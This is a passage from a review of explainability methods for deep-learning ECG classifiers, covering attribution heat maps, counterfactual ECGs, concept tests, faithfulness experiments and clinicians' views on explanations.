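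When the network predicted sex, the maps highlighted the downslope of the R wave. Hicks and colleagues followed this up with a logistic regression, in which QRS duration alone predicted sex correctly in 69% of people. Adding the heights and timing of the R and S waves raised this to 73%, compared with 89% for the network. The highlighted region did contain information about sex, but these measurements left most of the network's advantage unexplained.

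### Covering up part of the trace

A more direct method is to remove a piece of the ECG and run the network again:

score(piece) = f(x) − f(x with the piece covered)

Occlusion needs no gradients and works even if the network's code is closed. Hicks and colleagues used a variant that measures how much accuracy is lost when one wave at a time in the median beat is replaced with a straight line. Covering the P wave raised the average error in the PR interval from 2.7 ms to 33 ms, while covering the T wave raised it only to 3.8 ms. The network therefore depended on the T wave much less than a reader of the Grad-CAM map might have thought. Accuracy in predicting sex fell from 88.8% to 62.4% without the QRS complex, to 79.8% without the T wave and to 87.5% without the P wave.

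Covering parts of the ECG also gave a clue about how a network can estimate heart rate from a single beat. The average error rose from 1.6 to 4.8 beats per minute when the T wave was covered, a larger increase than for either of the other waves. This fits FactorECG's redrawn beats, which showed a shorter QT interval at fast heart rates.

These results assume that a partly covered ECG is still a valid input. A heartbeat with a straight line in place of its QRS complex is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the effect may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. The choice of filling also matters, just as the choice of baseline does. For example, if the P wave is missing, drawing a flat line where it would have been changes nothing, so the score is again zero.

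Covering one piece at a time also fails when two pieces carry the same information. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if it detects a tall R wave in V5 or V6, and 0 otherwise. In a patient with tall R waves in both leads, covering either lead leaves the score at 1, so neither appears to matter.

### Shapley-based scores

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by covering pieces in every possible combination. If n is the number of pieces and f(S) is the network's score when only the pieces in the set S are visible, then

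φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out piece i. In words, the software uncovers the pieces one by one, notes how much the score changes when piece i appears, and averages over all the orders in which it could do this. In the example, whichever lead comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each lead comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

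The number of combinations doubles with each added piece. Dividing a median beat into three waves in each of 12 leads makes 36 pieces and about 69 billion combinations. Programs therefore sample the orders at random or use shortcuts, as the SHAP family of methods does. The user has to decide how many pieces to make and how many samples to draw. Arends and colleagues increased such settings until the maps stopped changing visibly, and note that there is no objective criterion for choosing the settings.

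Shapley values divide the score among the pieces of the signal according to a precise definition of fairness, but they have the same problem of choosing what replaces a covered piece. If the replacement is a flat line, the missing wave again gets a value of zero for the invented P-wave detector.

### Different maps for the same network

Jang and Jo (2026) used *ExECG*, a software package from the Korean company Medical AI, to apply six attribution methods to one detector of atrial fibrillation. Saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM (a finer-grained variant) all highlighted the P-wave region, while integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++ highlighted other parts of the trace. Jang and Jo take the agreement among the first four as a sign that the detector relies on the P wave.

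That may be right, but the four methods are not independent, since all of them use the network's gradients. Which methods agreed also changed with the task. For a network that estimates blood potassium, integrated gradients, saliency and SmoothGrad all highlighted the T wave, while the Grad-CAM methods highlighted both the T wave and the QRS complex.

Averaging saliency maps over many patients can remove some of the noise in individual maps. Wagner and colleagues took the 100 ECGs with the highest score for each diagnosis, aligned the beats and averaged the maps. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, the strongest areas were the R peaks in V5, V1 and V6. An averaged map describes a group, so it is more useful to a developer than to a doctor with one patient. Averaging also hides anything that varies from beat to beat.

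No attribution method can show an irregular rhythm well, even on a full recording, because the irregularity lies in the differences between intervals and a heat map can only colour points. Another limitation, which Rudin raised, is that heat maps show where a network responded but not what it responded to. The three approaches below try to provide this information.

### Generated counterfactual ECGs

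Changing the voltages directly is a poor way to produce a counterfactual, because a search can often find tiny alterations that no doctor would notice but that reverse a network's output. Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, therefore search only among ECGs that a second network can generate. Their method has four steps:

1. A generator G learns to turn a list of numbers, w, into a realistic 12-lead ECG. It learned from 300,000 hospital recordings, in competition with another network that tried to tell its ECGs from real ones.
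2. An encoder finds the numbers w₀ for which the generated ECG comes closest to the patient's.
3. The software runs the generated ECG through the diagnostic network and changes w slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a chosen target, such as atrial fibrillation.
4. It repeats the third step a set number of times and draws the result over the original.

In symbols, each repetition is

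w ← w − η × ∇ error(f(G(w)), target)

where η sets the size of the step. Jang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ECGs. When they pushed a detector towards atrial fibrillation, the average height of the P wave fell from 0.09 to 0.04 mV and the variability of the time between beats rose from 46 to 85 ms. When they pushed a potassium network towards higher levels, the T wave grew from 0.18 to 0.58 mV and the QRS complex widened from 96 to 122 ms. These are textbook signs of the two conditions, and the results include both the direction of each change and the rhythm.

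The textbook signs could, however, come from the generator. It was trained on ECGs from real patients, in whom missing P waves and an irregular rhythm usually occur together. Suppose a detector responds only to P waves. The search will move toward ECGs with smaller P waves, and the generator may add an irregular rhythm along with them. A doctor would then wrongly conclude that the detector uses the rhythm. The counterfactual shows that a combination of changes is enough to alter the output, but not which of those changes affected it. To find out, a developer would have to make each change separately.

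The counterfactual for Jang and Jo's potassium network had a longer PR interval, which none of the heat maps had indicated, and they present this as something that attribution misses. They may be right, but high potassium lengthens the PR interval in real patients, so the generator could have added the change even if the network doesn't use it.

The formula also has no penalty for moving far from the original ECG. Jang and colleagues rely on the starting point and the generator to preserve the patient's features. In one of Jang and Jo's examples, the probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.77. The P waves shrank and the rhythm became irregular, but the heights of the beats also began to vary, a change that Jang and Jo say is not directly attributable to atrial fibrillation. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes an alternative that starts from real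 ECGs of another class, aligns their R peaks with the patient's and keeps the number of changes small. It uses SHAP scores to identify the important features, so errors in the scores can carry over to the counterfactual.

A diagnostic network may also rely on electrical interference or another artefact that the generator does not reproduce. No generated ECG can then reveal this fault, and the counterfactual may wrongly suggest that the network uses only medical features.

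One safeguard is to test the method on networks whose correct explanation is known. Jang, Jo and colleagues did this in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (2024), using six networks that each estimate one measurement, such as T-wave height or the PR interval. Changing an ECG to raise a network's output increased the matching measurement, and changing it to lower the output decreased that measurement. A stricter test would also require all the other measurements to stay the same.

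Doctors have no such check when the network detects something they cannot see. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* applies the counterfactual method to a network that screens for weak pumping of the heart in patients with left bundle branch block. The text lists taller R waves and shallower, narrower S waves as the most important features, but the caption to the same example lists longer QRS and QT intervals and altered T waves. A counterfactual changes many features at once, so the reader still has to decide which to emphasise.

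### Tests for named concepts

A developer may want to know whether a network uses a particular sign, such as a wide QRS complex. Wagner and colleagues studied this using testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They collected ECGs with a QRS duration of at least 120 ms and a random set without that feature, and recorded the activity each ECG produced in one layer of the network. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets based on this activity. The direction v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "wide QRS" in that layer.

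The next step is to see whether moving in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis:

sensitivity(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the layer's activity for an ECG and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the output. The TCAV score is the share of ECGs with the diagnosis that have a positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 ECGs with left bundle branch block have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

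Chance can produce a high score, so Wagner and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of random examples on each of ten trained copies of the network. They accepted a concept only if the linear classifier was more than 70% accurate, the middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25, and that range excluded 0.5. In two network designs, a wide QRS complex supported a prediction of left bundle branch block, and abnormal Q waves supported a prediction of a past heart attack. Their saliency maps could not have established the first result because such maps cannot represent width.

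They also tested concepts that are not signs of disease. Female sex counted towards a normal result in both designs, probably because women had a larger share of normal ECGs in the data. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a network relies on a patient's sex even when sex is not an input.

The score counts how often the effect is positive and ignores its size, so a concept that raises every patient's log-odds by a trivial amount gets the maximum score of 1. The direction may also represent something that is only correlated with the concept. One concept tested was the Sokolow-Lyon index, a sign of left ventricular hypertrophy that adds the height of the R wave in V5 to the depth of the S wave in V1. The test indicated that both networks use the index, but the averaged saliency maps for hypertrophy highlighted the R waves and hardly any of the S wave. A network that responds only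 to the R wave could pass the test, because patients with a high index usually have a tall R wave.

The choice of concept can make the test circular. Jang and Jo tested their detector of atrial fibrillation for the concept "atrial fibrillation" and got high scores in every layer. These scores confirm that the detector responds to ECGs with atrial fibrillation, which its accuracy had already shown. Testing for "no P wave" and "irregular rhythm" separately would have been more informative.

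### Time-localized clusters

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) instead derive the categories from the network's activity. They take the outputs of its last three blocks, stretch them to a common length and describe each moment of the ECG by the combined activity at that time. They then group similar moments into 20 clusters with the standard k-means algorithm and colour the trace by cluster, strongly where a moment clearly belongs to its cluster and faintly where it lies between several.

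They applied this to a network that sorts ECGs into normal and four groups of abnormalities. The network was given no explicit information about P, QRS and T waves, but the clusters largely matched them. Three clusters corresponded to the start, peak and end of the T wave in normal ECGs.

To find out how much of the network's information the clusters retain, Boubekki and colleagues trained a random forest using only the share of each ECG that falls in each cluster. Its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.79 for the network and 0.56 for a random forest trained on the raw voltages. The cluster-based forest missed more abnormalities than the network, with a recall of 0.60 against 0.68. The clusters evidently hold most of the information the network needs for this task. The comparison doesn't show whether the network's last layer uses that information in a similar way, since two classifiers can reach the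 same answers in different ways.

The method leaves out that last layer, so strong colours show how clearly a moment fits its cluster, not how much it affects the diagnosis. When Boubekki and colleagues compared the certainty of the clusters with Grad-CAM importance, the two patterns were very different. A doctor used to heat maps would probably misread a strongly coloured QRS complex as the reason for the diagnosis.

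The clusters also have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents. Some have no medical meaning. In a network that estimates age, two of the 20 clusters corresponded to the padding that the software adds at either end of the recording.

In one case, the network classified an ECG labelled "conduction disturbance" as normal. Most of the beats had the usual colours, while three extra beats from the ventricles fell into a cluster associated with conduction disturbances. The network's internal activity had distinguished these beats from the rest, but with only three in ten seconds, the overall result was still "normal".

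## Tests of whether the explanations are faithful

A cardiologist cannot tell by looking at a heat map whether it is faithful, so researchers test heat maps by changing the network or the ECG and seeing what happens. Adebayo and colleagues introduced one of the best-known tests in 2018, for networks that recognise images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew its heat maps again. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that reflects the learning should look completely different. According to Arends and colleagues, some methods in image studies of this kind gave nearly identical maps before and after.

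A method that fails this test cannot be showing only what the network learned. Passing requires only that the map depends on the weights in some way, so a method that passes may still highlight the wrong part of the ECG. Researchers therefore add a perturbation test, in which they disturb the points that a map ranks highest, run the network again and measure how much worse it does.

### Four experiments in Utrecht

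Arends and colleagues ran the broadest set of such tests on ECGs. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks on the same median-beat data, starting each from different random weights. They then applied 12 attribution methods to the 90 networks, using 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients excluded from training, and produced more than 1.5 million maps. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so inaccurate networks are an unlikely cause of bad maps.

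Three of the experiments compare maps by their correlation, which is 1 if two maps rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Maps from different families of explanation methods had little in common. Saliency and SmoothGrad agreed well because both measure how sensitive the score is to each voltage. Gradient times input starts from the same gradients but did not correlate with either of them. It was moderately similar to methods that use a baseline, such as integrated gradients. Correlations among the baseline methods ranged from 0.34 to 0.96, while those among methods based on the network's internal activity, such as Grad-CAM, were mostly below 0.10.

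The explanation methods measure different things, so low agreement between them does not show that any one method is wrong. But it does mean that the developer's choice of method determines much of what the doctor will see.

The team next compared explanation maps of the same ECG from networks that differed only in their starting weights. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, with an average correlation of 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM the least, at 0.29. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. Agreement varied most for plain Grad-CAM, whose maps might match closely for one pair of networks and hardly at all for another.

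**Dependence on the weights.** For the randomization test, the team took one network trained to detect atrial fibrillation and randomized its weights layer by layer, starting at the output. Within three steps, the maps from every method had lost much of their resemblance to the originals, at about the same rate as the network lost accuracy. Most correlations with the original maps ended near zero. Those for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a variant of saliency) fell more slowly and stayed above zero even when every layer was random. Part of what these three methods show therefore comes from the ECG or the network's design and doesn't depend on what the network learned.

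**Replacing the highlighted points.** In the last experiment, the team replaced the 1% of points that a map ranked highest with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little random noise. They repeated this 30 times, until they had replaced 30% of the input.

| Method that chose the points | AUROC after disturbing 30% of them |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
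| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Without the points that SmoothGrad marked as most important, the networks did no better than guessing. Without the regions that Grad-CAM marked as most important, they were nearly as accurate as before. But when the team randomized the networks' weights, Grad-CAM's maps stopped resembling the originals, as a faithful method's should, while SmoothGrad's still resembled them. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore have recommended either method, depending on which one they ran.

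### Whether retrained networks use different features

The low agreement between maps of retrained networks could arise even if the maps are faithful, because two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. In left ventricular hypertrophy, for example, tall R waves in V5 and deep S waves in V1 often occur together, so one network could rely mainly on the R waves and another on the S waves, with the same AUROC.

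Arends and colleagues cite the principle that two networks which compute the same function should get the same explanation. The principle does not strictly apply here, because networks with similar AUROCs may compute different functions. The paper also accepts that training from different starting weights can produce different but equally valid internal representations. Such differences could account for the disagreement without the explanations being unfaithful, but the figures by diagnosis support this only weakly. Averaged over all methods, agreement was highest for first-degree AV block, at 0.62, where a network has fewer signs to choose from, and lowest for hypertrophy and low QRS voltage, at 0.54.

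*Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* (Zannini, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that training can move a network from one sign to another without much change in accuracy. The Dresden team first trained a network to predict how much the time between beats varies, then retrained it to detect atrial fibrillation, freezing some of the early layers so that retraining could not change them. With three frozen layers, accuracy was 95.2%, against 95.0% for the original network. As the team froze more layers, the heat maps concentrated more on the R peaks, whose score rose by up to 145%, though accuracy had dropped to 87% by then. The maps of a second network, first trained to find P waves, moved towards the P waves instead. Inferring these changes from heat maps is somewhat circular, but the maps moved as one would expect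 from the earlier training.

Real differences between networks cannot fully account for the Utrecht results, because all 12 methods explained the same networks, yet their average agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.82. High agreement is not necessarily a good sign, since a method that ignored the weights and traced the outline of the ECG would agree perfectly across all ten networks. SmoothGrad had the highest agreement and was also one of the three methods whose maps partly survived randomization, so some of its consistency may come from insensitivity to the weights.

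Even a faithful heat map describes only one trained copy of a network, and another copy might use a different sign in the ECG. Researchers who study heat maps to discover unknown signs of disease would therefore need to check that the same sign appears in many copies.

### Other tests and other winners

Wagner and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks for which the right explanation is known in advance. Each network had to output the height of a P, R or T wave, so a good attribution map should highlight that wave. Only saliency passed, and Grad-CAM also failed a later test in Utrecht.

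Grad-CAM did best, however, in a study from Seoul. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, compared 11 methods on a network that looks for premature beats in about eight seconds of a single-lead recording. The data included a label for every beat, so the team could check whether a map picked out the abnormal one. They did this in two ways:

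- The localization score takes as many of the highest-ranked points as the abnormal beats contain, and divides the overlap between the two sets by their combined size. Grad-CAM scored 0.48, integrated gradients 0.22 and a random map 0.11.
- The pointing game asks only whether the single highest-ranked point falls on an abnormal beat. Grad-CAM succeeded 70% of the time, integrated gradients 68% and a random map 19%.

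Their third measure was a perturbation test. They replaced 64 ms stretches of the ECG with their average, once starting with the most important stretch and once starting with the least important, and measured the gap between the two curves. Grad-CAM scored 0.89, about the same as integrated gradients, while saliency scored only 0.35.

The difference in task probably explains much of the conflict with Utrecht. A premature beat fills a large part of a second, so Grad-CAM's coarse timing is good enough to mark the right beat. A median beat contains only one heartbeat, so the method has to separate waves that may be a tenth of a second apart. Two of the three measures also compare maps with human labels, so they test plausibility. A beat counts as premature partly because it comes early, so a network could use the gap after the preceding normal beat. A faithful map of such a network might highlight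 the normal beat, and the pointing game would count that as a miss.

The published scores for saliency and guided backpropagation are identical to four decimal places on all three measures. Two different methods are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the software may have computed the same map for both.

Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *xECGArch*, showed how much the results of these tests depend on how researchers disturb the signal. They built two networks to detect atrial fibrillation from lead II. One network's final layers draw on 0.6-second windows, so it has to rely on the shape of single beats, while the other's draw on the full ten seconds and can use the rhythm. They compared 13 explanation methods on both networks by replacing the points each method ranked highest, once with interpolated values and once with zeros, and recording how fast the network's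 error grew.

| Method | Short window, interpolated | Long window, interpolated | Short window, zeros | Long window, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.546 | 0.817 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| Gradient times input | 0.270 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.712 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 0.427 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 0.297 |
| Random points | 0.129 | 0.087 | 0.252 | 0.303 |

Higher scores mean that the error grew faster. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows only evidence in favour of a result, scored highest on average when points were replaced with interpolated values. With zeros instead, on the same networks and maps, it did no better than choosing points at random, and gradient times input scored highest.

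Goettling and colleagues trust the interpolated results more. Interpolating random points had almost no effect until they had altered about 70% of the recording, whereas setting random points to zero increased the error from the start. They had rescaled each ECG to run from 0 to 1, so zero was the lowest value in the recording, not the flat line between beats. Each zeroed point therefore added an artificial downward spike, which caused some of the error.

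Another reason to discount the win for gradient times input is that the test measures roughly what the method computes. If a point has voltage x and gradient g, setting it to zero lowers the network's score by roughly x × g, which is how the method defines importance.

In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) had medical experts judge the maps from nine methods and also ran a perturbation test. The two assessments disagreed considerably, as one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Some methods were clearly worse than others, but the best one depended on which ECG measurement the network was estimating. Storås and colleagues recommend applying several methods. That helps a developer who can test each one, but a doctor who receives several conflicting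 maps has no way to choose between them.

### Why saliency passes some tests and fails others

Saliency did well in Wagner's test and the Utrecht perturbation test, but poorly in the Seoul test and the randomization test. The way saliency is defined explains most of this pattern.

If a network outputs the height of the P wave, its gradient at the wave's peak should be 1, because raising the peak by 0.01 mV should raise the output by 0.01 mV. If the network also has a stray gradient of 0.1 at the R peak, saliency gives the P wave ten times the score of the R wave. With gradient times input, a P wave of 0.15 mV and an R wave of 1.5 mV both score 0.15, so the map doesn't show which wave the network measures. Wagner's test therefore suits saliency well.

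The Utrecht perturbation test also suits gradient-based explanations, because the team added noise to the points they replaced, and noise alters the score most where the gradient is steep. SmoothGrad fits the test even better because it computes its gradients after adding noise. SmoothGrad's success is good evidence that the networks were sensitive to changes at the points it highlighted, but weaker evidence that those points produced the original diagnosis.

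The aim of the Seoul study was to find the beat that set off the alarm. Saliency can also highlight normal beats that did not cause the alarm, because a network can be sensitive to small changes in them.

Saliency probably failed the randomization test because it discards the gradient's sign. Even a network with random weights tends to respond more strongly to a QRS complex than to a flat stretch, so its saliency map has high values in much the same places as the trained network's. In methods that keep the sign, random weights make the scores positive or negative at random, so the resemblance averages out.

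Saliency had the same strength and weakness in tests on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (2023) used simulated data, so the right answer was known. Saliency found the planted signal well, but its maps changed little when the researchers trained the network on random labels or randomized its weights. DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a baseline, best combined accuracy in finding the signal with sensitivity to these changes.

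### Maps that passed

Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, report much better results for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Their network sorts single heartbeats from one lead into five classes. Removing the 20% of the input that the maps ranked highest cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random 20%. Restoring only the top 30% to an empty input recovered 91.3% of the original confidence. When the team randomized the network's weights, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.18. Under noise, the QRS complex's share of the total importance fell only from 61.4% to 58.9%.

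These results show that a developer can find maps that pass both kinds of test for a particular network. The task is favourable, however, because the QRS complex is the tallest part of the trace and its shape separates several of the classes, so a method that merely highlights tall waves would do well. Fatima and colleagues give one set of figures for the two methods together, so the reader cannot tell whether both passed. Their network also receives the intervals between beats as a separate input, and a heat map of the heartbeat cannot show how much they contributed.

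Changing the input may help more than changing the attribution method. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) studied networks that look for a dangerously long QT interval in pictures of single heartbeats. They drew every beat twice, once as a plain black trace and once with the area under the QT interval filled with colour. The colours depend on the heart rate and follow a chart that doctors use to judge the interval. They trained two otherwise identical networks on recordings of 22 volunteers, one on each kind of picture, and tested both on 873 people with epilepsy from the UK Biobank, 17 of whom were at risk.

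The network with coloured input was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.72. Its maps were also more stable under small changes to the picture for all eight attribution methods, and for seven of them the maps concentrated more on the QT region. Hutchinson and colleagues measured faithfulness by how far the predicted risk fell when they disturbed the highlighted regions. It seemed to improve greatly, with the score for occlusion rising from −0.63 to 0.82.

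They then found that most of this gain was an artefact. The colour network flagged 85 of the 125 at-risk beats, and the plain one only 23. If a network already gives a beat a low risk, disturbing the picture can hardly lower it further, so the map gets a poor faithfulness score however good it is. Within the colour network, faithfulness scores correlated with predicted risk at 0.91 to 0.96. On the 20 beats that both networks got right, the maps for coloured beats were still more stable and better placed for six of seven methods, but they were no longer more faithful, and for three methods they were less faithful.

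Any perturbation test that measures a fall in confidence can have this fault. Suh and colleagues largely avoided it by testing only ECGs that the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence.

The colours also come from the same chart that supplied the labels, so the pictures already contained part of the answer. The team has not yet tested arbitrary colours, which would show whether the maps improved because of the medical design or because networks pretrained on photographs handle coloured pictures better. Grad-CAM's faithfulness score was very close to zero with either kind of picture.

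### One hospital and one kind of network

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the Utrecht results come from one hospital and one network design and were not tested on outside data. The instability might come partly from that hospital's ECGs or from that design. The randomization test is even more limited, because Arends and colleagues ran it on a single network for atrial fibrillation to save computing time.

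Findings from Wagner's team, the Dresden group and the Seoul group partly address this objection. They used different patients and different networks and also found that methods gave conflicting results, but they did not agree on which method is best. The general warning is therefore supported by evidence from much more than one hospital, while the ranking of the 12 methods may not hold elsewhere. Almost all the networks in these studies are convolutional. The newer transformers and foundation models remain largely untested, and a method that suits one design may not suit another.

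Arends and colleagues conclude that developers should treat attribution maps as exploratory tools, justify their choice of method and test it on the task at hand. A hospital therefore needs evidence from the supplier's own network that the supplier's heat maps are faithful, even if a published study reported good results for the same method.

### Why ECGs are hard to explain

Researchers developed most attribution methods for photographs. ECGs differ from photographs in several ways that make attribution maps worse or tests of their faithfulness harder to interpret.

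Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, applied 13 explanation methods to four networks and averaged the resulting importance maps over many heartbeats. They compared the averages with the parts of the heartbeat used for diagnosis in clinical guidelines, such as the ST segment for poor blood supply to the heart. Methods that multiply by the voltage produced maps that mostly followed the height of the trace. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between importance and height averaged 0.69.

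One version of layer-wise relevance propagation put only 4.6% of its total score on the ST segment, compared with 38% for a random map. When the team changed the method to use only the sign of each voltage, the share rose to 63.8%. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than a random map for at least one of the four conditions.

Gumpfer and colleagues say they tested plausibility, since a network might have learned not to rely on the ST segment. But the network stayed the same when the method changed, so the rise from 4.6% to 63.8% must come from the method. Methods that highlight the same tall waves whatever the diagnosis are also suspect, even if we don't know what each network had learned.

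Attribution methods score voltages, so they cannot directly score a long PR interval, which is a time between two waves. If the P wave moves slightly earlier, the voltage rises on one side of the wave and falls on the other. A network that measures the interval therefore has gradients of opposite sign on the two sides, and a saliency map, which drops the sign, highlights the whole P wave. A doctor cannot distinguish this map from that of a network that responds to the wave's size. Tests based on guideline regions have a related problem, because importance at the start of the QRS complex may be correct, since the interval ends there, but it falls at the edge of the region or just outside it.

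Many attribution methods give a missing P wave a score of zero, and perturbation tests also fail to account for its absence. Goettling and colleagues point out that smoothing an ECG that shows atrial fibrillation never inserts a P wave, so the network's diagnosis is unlikely to change, however good the attribution map is. They suggest exchanging features between ECGs instead, such as putting real P waves into a recording with atrial fibrillation and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

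A ten-second recording contains about a dozen heartbeats, and most carry the same information. If researchers erase the P wave in one beat, the network can use the others. An explanation map may also highlight a few beats for no medical reason. In one recording without atrial fibrillation, gradient times input strongly highlighted two P waves out of 14 regular beats. A doctor might waste time looking for something special about those two. Arends and colleagues avoided the problem by using median beats, but their results cannot show how well the methods handle rhythm.

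The six limb leads contain only two independent signals, so a network trained to output the height of the R wave in lead II can calculate it from leads I and III. If it does, a map that highlights leads I and III is correct, although it looks wrong. This redundancy complicates Wagner's test for the limb leads. It also weakens perturbation tests, because disturbing lead II alone leaves its information available in the other limb leads.

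### Where but not what

Even a faithful map shows where a network responded but not what it responded to, a limit Rudin pointed out. Arends and colleagues add that a map scores each point separately, whereas doctors often rely on combinations. A raised ST segment in V2 and V3 can be normal, but it suggests a heart attack if other leads show the opposite change or there are new Q waves.

To describe what is missing, they propose six levels of explainability.

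| Level | What the system gives the doctor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No explainability | A result only | Atrial fibrillation, 97% |
| 1. Localization | The part of the ECG that mattered | A heat map over the P-wave region in V1 |
| 2. Feature modulation | How a change in the ECG would alter the result | A shorter PR interval makes sinus rhythm more likely |
| 3. Named features | The medical name of the finding | ST elevation in V2 |
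| 4. Causal reasoning | Why the finding supports the diagnosis | ST elevation in the lower leads, with opposite changes elsewhere, suggests a heart attack |
| 5. Expert-level explanation | Findings combined with the patient's history, published evidence and likely course | Poor blood supply is likely given the ST elevation and history, and Q waves may soon follow |

Heat maps are on level 1. Arends and colleagues think counterfactuals and prototypes could reach levels 2 and 3, but they tested neither and warn that both depend on the quality of the underlying model.

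The levels rank explanations by how much information they give the doctor, not by whether they are faithful. A language model could write a fluent level 5 explanation of another network's result without access to that network's calculation. Each level therefore needs its own tests of faithfulness, and for ECG counterfactuals these have barely begun. Jang, Jo and colleagues checked counterfactuals on six networks that each estimate a known measurement, but researchers have not yet run counterfactual tests as broad as the Utrecht experiments.

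## What clinicians say about explanations in interviews and ratings

Researchers can test faithfulness without involving a doctor, and few have asked doctors what they think of explanations. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* cites a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. Of these studies, 11% involved clinical experts and 43% did not validate their explanations. Gumpfer and colleagues also find that research on ECG explanations rarely includes structured judgement by clinicians. The existing interview studies of ECG software had 12 to 31 participants, and most rating studies had fewer.

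### Interviews about ECG software

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 UK clinicians, including eight emergency doctors and five cardiologists. Most distrusted the programs in current ECG machines, which some called "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous". Several had learned in training to ignore the printed reading. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a heart attack that the doctor could not find on the trace.

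The clinicians were more hopeful about future AI. Most said they did not necessarily need to know how it reached a result, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor said "I actually want to know less", because staff already have too much to deal with. Others said that current programs are black boxes too, and that experienced doctors rely partly on instinct. A few wanted explanations, for example to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients that doctors understand their tools.

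The interviewers defined explainability as the ability to understand every step an algorithm takes to produce its output. A doctor who does not need that much detail may still want to know which interval was too long. The clinicians' answer also assumed that the software had already been shown to be accurate, which is difficult to do. In effect, they were willing to rely on extrinsic trust if there was evidence to support it.

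The team showed clinicians ECGs coloured by a rule-based method, with cool colours for a normal QT interval and warm colours for a long one. The clinicians liked seeing what the software had considered, but the readable rules behind the colours seemed to matter less to them. Because the team was developing this method and had reason to hope for more interest in explainability, its report of limited interest is more credible.

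One anaesthetist said that highlighting part of the trace "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which is the reaction that critics of heat maps fear. Another clinician worried that highlighting one area would lead doctors to neglect the rest.

Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, found more divided opinions among 12 physicians in Stockholm. All routinely saw readings from the same conventional ECG program, and none had used the newer AI in practice. Several considered the conventional program reliable for recognising normal ECGs and measuring intervals, but others complained of false alarms.

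Some of the Stockholm physicians thought transparency essential and compared opaque algorithms to oracles. Others said full transparency might be neither possible nor necessary, and one gave the example of troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. According to the paper, the same physician also demanded to know which part of the ECG the algorithm had considered. The two views are compatible, because a doctor can want to know where to look on the trace without wanting to follow the network's calculations.

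Another physician wanted firmer evidence of atrial fibrillation than an AI's output alone, but thought the output might be enough for some other results, as it is for a blood test for inflammation. A colleague said that developers must validate the software and make clear when a doctor may rely on it, which is close to asking for warranted trust. The troponin comparison also depends on validation.

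Eight of the 12 Stockholm physicians joined through referrals from earlier participants, so they may share a professional circle and its opinions.

For *Healthcare Providers’ Perceptions and Multi-Level Determinants of Adoption*, Boltena, El-Khatib and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 doctors and nurses at nine hospitals in Ethiopia, five of which were piloting an AI system for reading ECGs. Participants said their trust depended on accuracy, good data and validation against expert readings. One head nurse would accept an error of about 1% and would use a less accurate system only as a supporting guide. Some participants also wanted developers to train the system on data from local patients.

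Explanation was not among the six themes Boltena and colleagues drew from these interviews. But they do not list it as a topic in their interview guide either, so its absence is weak evidence that participants did not care about it. Many participants were more concerned with the shortage of specialists outside large hospitals. A heat map may be of little use in a clinic where nobody can read an ECG confidently, because the staff cannot judge whether it highlights the right wave.

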